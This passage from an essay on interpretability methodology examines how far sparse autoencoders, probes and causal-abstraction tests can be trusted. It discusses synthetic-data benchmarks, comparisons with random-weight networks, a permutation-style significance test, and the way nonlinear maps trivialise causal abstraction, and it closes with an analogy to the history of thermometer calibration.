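| Linear Representation Bench | 1,000 / 768 | 10 | 0% for ReLU and JumpReLU, 85% for TopK |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equally common features | 3,200 / 100 | 20 | 99.9% for TopK, 3 of 3,200 features for BatchTopK |
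| Korznikov and colleagues, features of varying frequency | 3,200 / 100 | 20 | 43% for TopK, 7–9% for three other designs |

The rows use different measures of recovery, so small differences between rows mean little. Korznikov and colleagues note that earlier tests typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions, which makes recovery easier. They used 32 times as many features as dimensions, a ratio similar to that of real dictionaries. They attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

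The main objection to such tests is that the researcher builds the SAE's assumptions into the data by making each synthetic activation a sparse sum of directions. Like Weber's critics, who used electrical pulses, the researcher calibrates the instrument on a signal that may not resemble the real one. A good result therefore shows only that, if its theory is true, the SAE works. A bad result is more informative because the SAE has failed in conditions that should suit it.

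SAEs did badly on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, but they might do better on real activations, if those have the assumed form. The test matched the ratio of features to dimensions, but the same ratio is harder to handle in a small space because random directions overlap more. Two random directions typically have an overlap of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.02 in 2,304, the size of the Gemma 2 2B activations they also studied. The synthetic data also had 20 features active in 100 dimensions, which is more per dimension than the 80 to 320 active latents they allowed for Gemma.

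Synthetic data are probably most useful for breaking one assumption at a time. Chanin and colleagues added a parent feature and a child feature and got absorption, which researchers then found in language models. Such experiments show which violation causes which artifact. To apply the results to a language model, researchers still need to know which violations occur in it.

### Networks that have learned nothing

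A network with random weights has learned nothing, so anything a tool reports about its learned concepts must be wrong. The test that exposed guided backpropagation applied this idea to image models, and Heap and colleagues applied it to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In most of these copies, the random weights in each matrix had the same average and spread as the trained ones. As a further control, they ran the trained network but replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

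Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, described 100 latents from each SAE, basing each description on texts that activated the latent. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

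The latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In a randomised copy of the largest model, one latent at layer 24 responded to the word "tasks". Another responded to the token "Stark" in the names of the town Starkville, a lighting company and the film character Tony Stark. Such latents score well because they are easy to describe.

A short calculation shows why an SAE finds them. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums of directions, a = Dz. If a layer multiplies them by a random matrix W, the result is

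Wa = (WD)z.

Only the directions have changed, not the code z. So the activations of a random linear layer can fit the SAE's forward model perfectly, with features that come entirely from the input. Nonlinear layers may even make the activations appear somewhat sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured noise through a small random network, an SAE could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input had known sparse features.

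An SAE latent for "tasks" therefore carries real information about the text, as the sentiment probe did on the random BERT. Heap and colleagues accept this and limit their conclusion to the scores. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

They also found a measure that does distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. Only trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

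Heap and colleagues cite other studies that found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In chess, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks, and in one-layer language models, description scores differed between the two. They suggest that chess differs because useful concepts there need not be rare, while in language a single rare word often has a clear meaning. Their own results all come from one family of models.

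Korznikov and colleagues randomised the tool instead of the network, by freezing parts of the SAE at random values or keeping them close to those values. On standard tests, these SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fit the latents, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's behaviour. If limiting what an SAE can learn barely changes a score, a high score is poor evidence that the SAE has found the right directions.

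### A statistical test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the random-network comparison into a formal test. Researchers apply the same tool to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. The paper reports three experiments with probes, each using 20 random copies:

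- **Sentiment of film reviews in BERT.** Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random copies.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M.** The random copies kept the trained input vectors, which already carry some geographical information. The trained network's final layers still exceeded them by about 25 standard deviations.

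The sentiment result is less damaging than it may seem, because a nonsignificant result from 20 random copies does not show that the trained network adds nothing. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, and a single copy that matches the trained network raises it to 0.095. If researchers test 12 layers and apply the simplest correction for multiple tests, they need at least 239 copies before any result can be significant at the usual 5% level. The trained network's advantage over the random copies also grew in later layers, according to the paper.

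*Dead Salmons* calls this test "a very low bar" and proposes a broader remedy, treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. They could then check whether only one explanation has the lowest error, and report how many others fit almost as well. This would make claims about circuits and latents much easier to compare. But researchers who consider only sparse linear dictionaries have already assumed that features are linear. The proposal makes that assumption explicit but provides no evidence for it.

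### What happens without the linear assumption

It might seem safer to drop the assumption and allow tools to look for features of any shape. Sutter and colleagues show that this would make one important kind of test almost meaningless. The test, called causal abstraction, checks whether a network follows a proposed algorithm:

1. Choose an intermediate variable in the algorithm and a layer of the network.
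2. Apply an invertible map to the layer's activation, and treat some of the resulting numbers as the variable.
3. Replace those numbers with their values from another input, convert everything back into an activation, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs match.

The score is the share of replacements after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Most researchers allow only linear maps between activations and the algorithm's variables, usually rotations. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can take any form, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, each layer must be able to produce every possible output, and the network must have enough neurons for the algorithm's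 variables. The set of possible inputs must also be countable, as it is for text.

Suppose a network reports whether two inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, are the same. Its first layer only copies them, so its activation is (x, y). The proposed algorithm first computes a variable, "same". A nonlinear map can turn (x, y) into (same, x), and this map is invertible because same and x determine y.

For the input (1, 0), "same" is 0. Replacing that value with the 1 from the input (1, 1) and converting back gives the activation (1, 1), and the network correctly answers that the inputs are the same. Every other replacement also works. The test seems to show that the first layer represents "same", although the map did all the comparing. A rotation could not have done this, because it only chooses new axes and leaves any comparison to the network.

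The general proof works the same way. If each activation still identifies the input, the map can compute any variable the algorithm uses from that activation. When mapping back to activations, it can produce one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that such a map is an extreme form of overfitting and that their theorem does not show anyone could learn it from limited data, but their experiments suggest that this is often possible. They used Pythia models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and uses it to choose one. With a sufficiently complex nonlinear map, the test gave near-perfect scores for the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, including the random starting weights,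 although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

One proposed algorithm failed in practice. In a separate task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, this algorithm copied the first input and compared it later. Its score stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear maps were too small for this case.

On the name task, linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained, so they passed the random-network control that complex maps failed. This is a good practical reason to prefer them, and it suggests that training makes some information easier to reach linearly. But nonlinear maps with only one or two layers also reached perfect scores as training went on, so the experiment does not show that linear maps are the correct choice. Researchers who restrict probes to linear readers face the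 same choice and also have no agreed way to make it.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, moved beyond Regnault's test by using the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule then used ordinary thermometers to measure how far real gases depart from ideal behavior, and the results made it possible to correct gas thermometers. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, in which scientists start with a standard they cannot fully justify and use it to find its own errors.

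Interpretability researchers have made at least one correction of this type. Engels and his co-authors found the circles for days and months by grouping SAE latents, so a tool that assigns one direction to each feature helped reveal features that need two. But Thomson had a definition of temperature that specified what a correct reading would be. Researchers can show that a dictionary is wrong in a particular case, but without a similar definition of a feature, they can't yet measure how far it is from a correct one.
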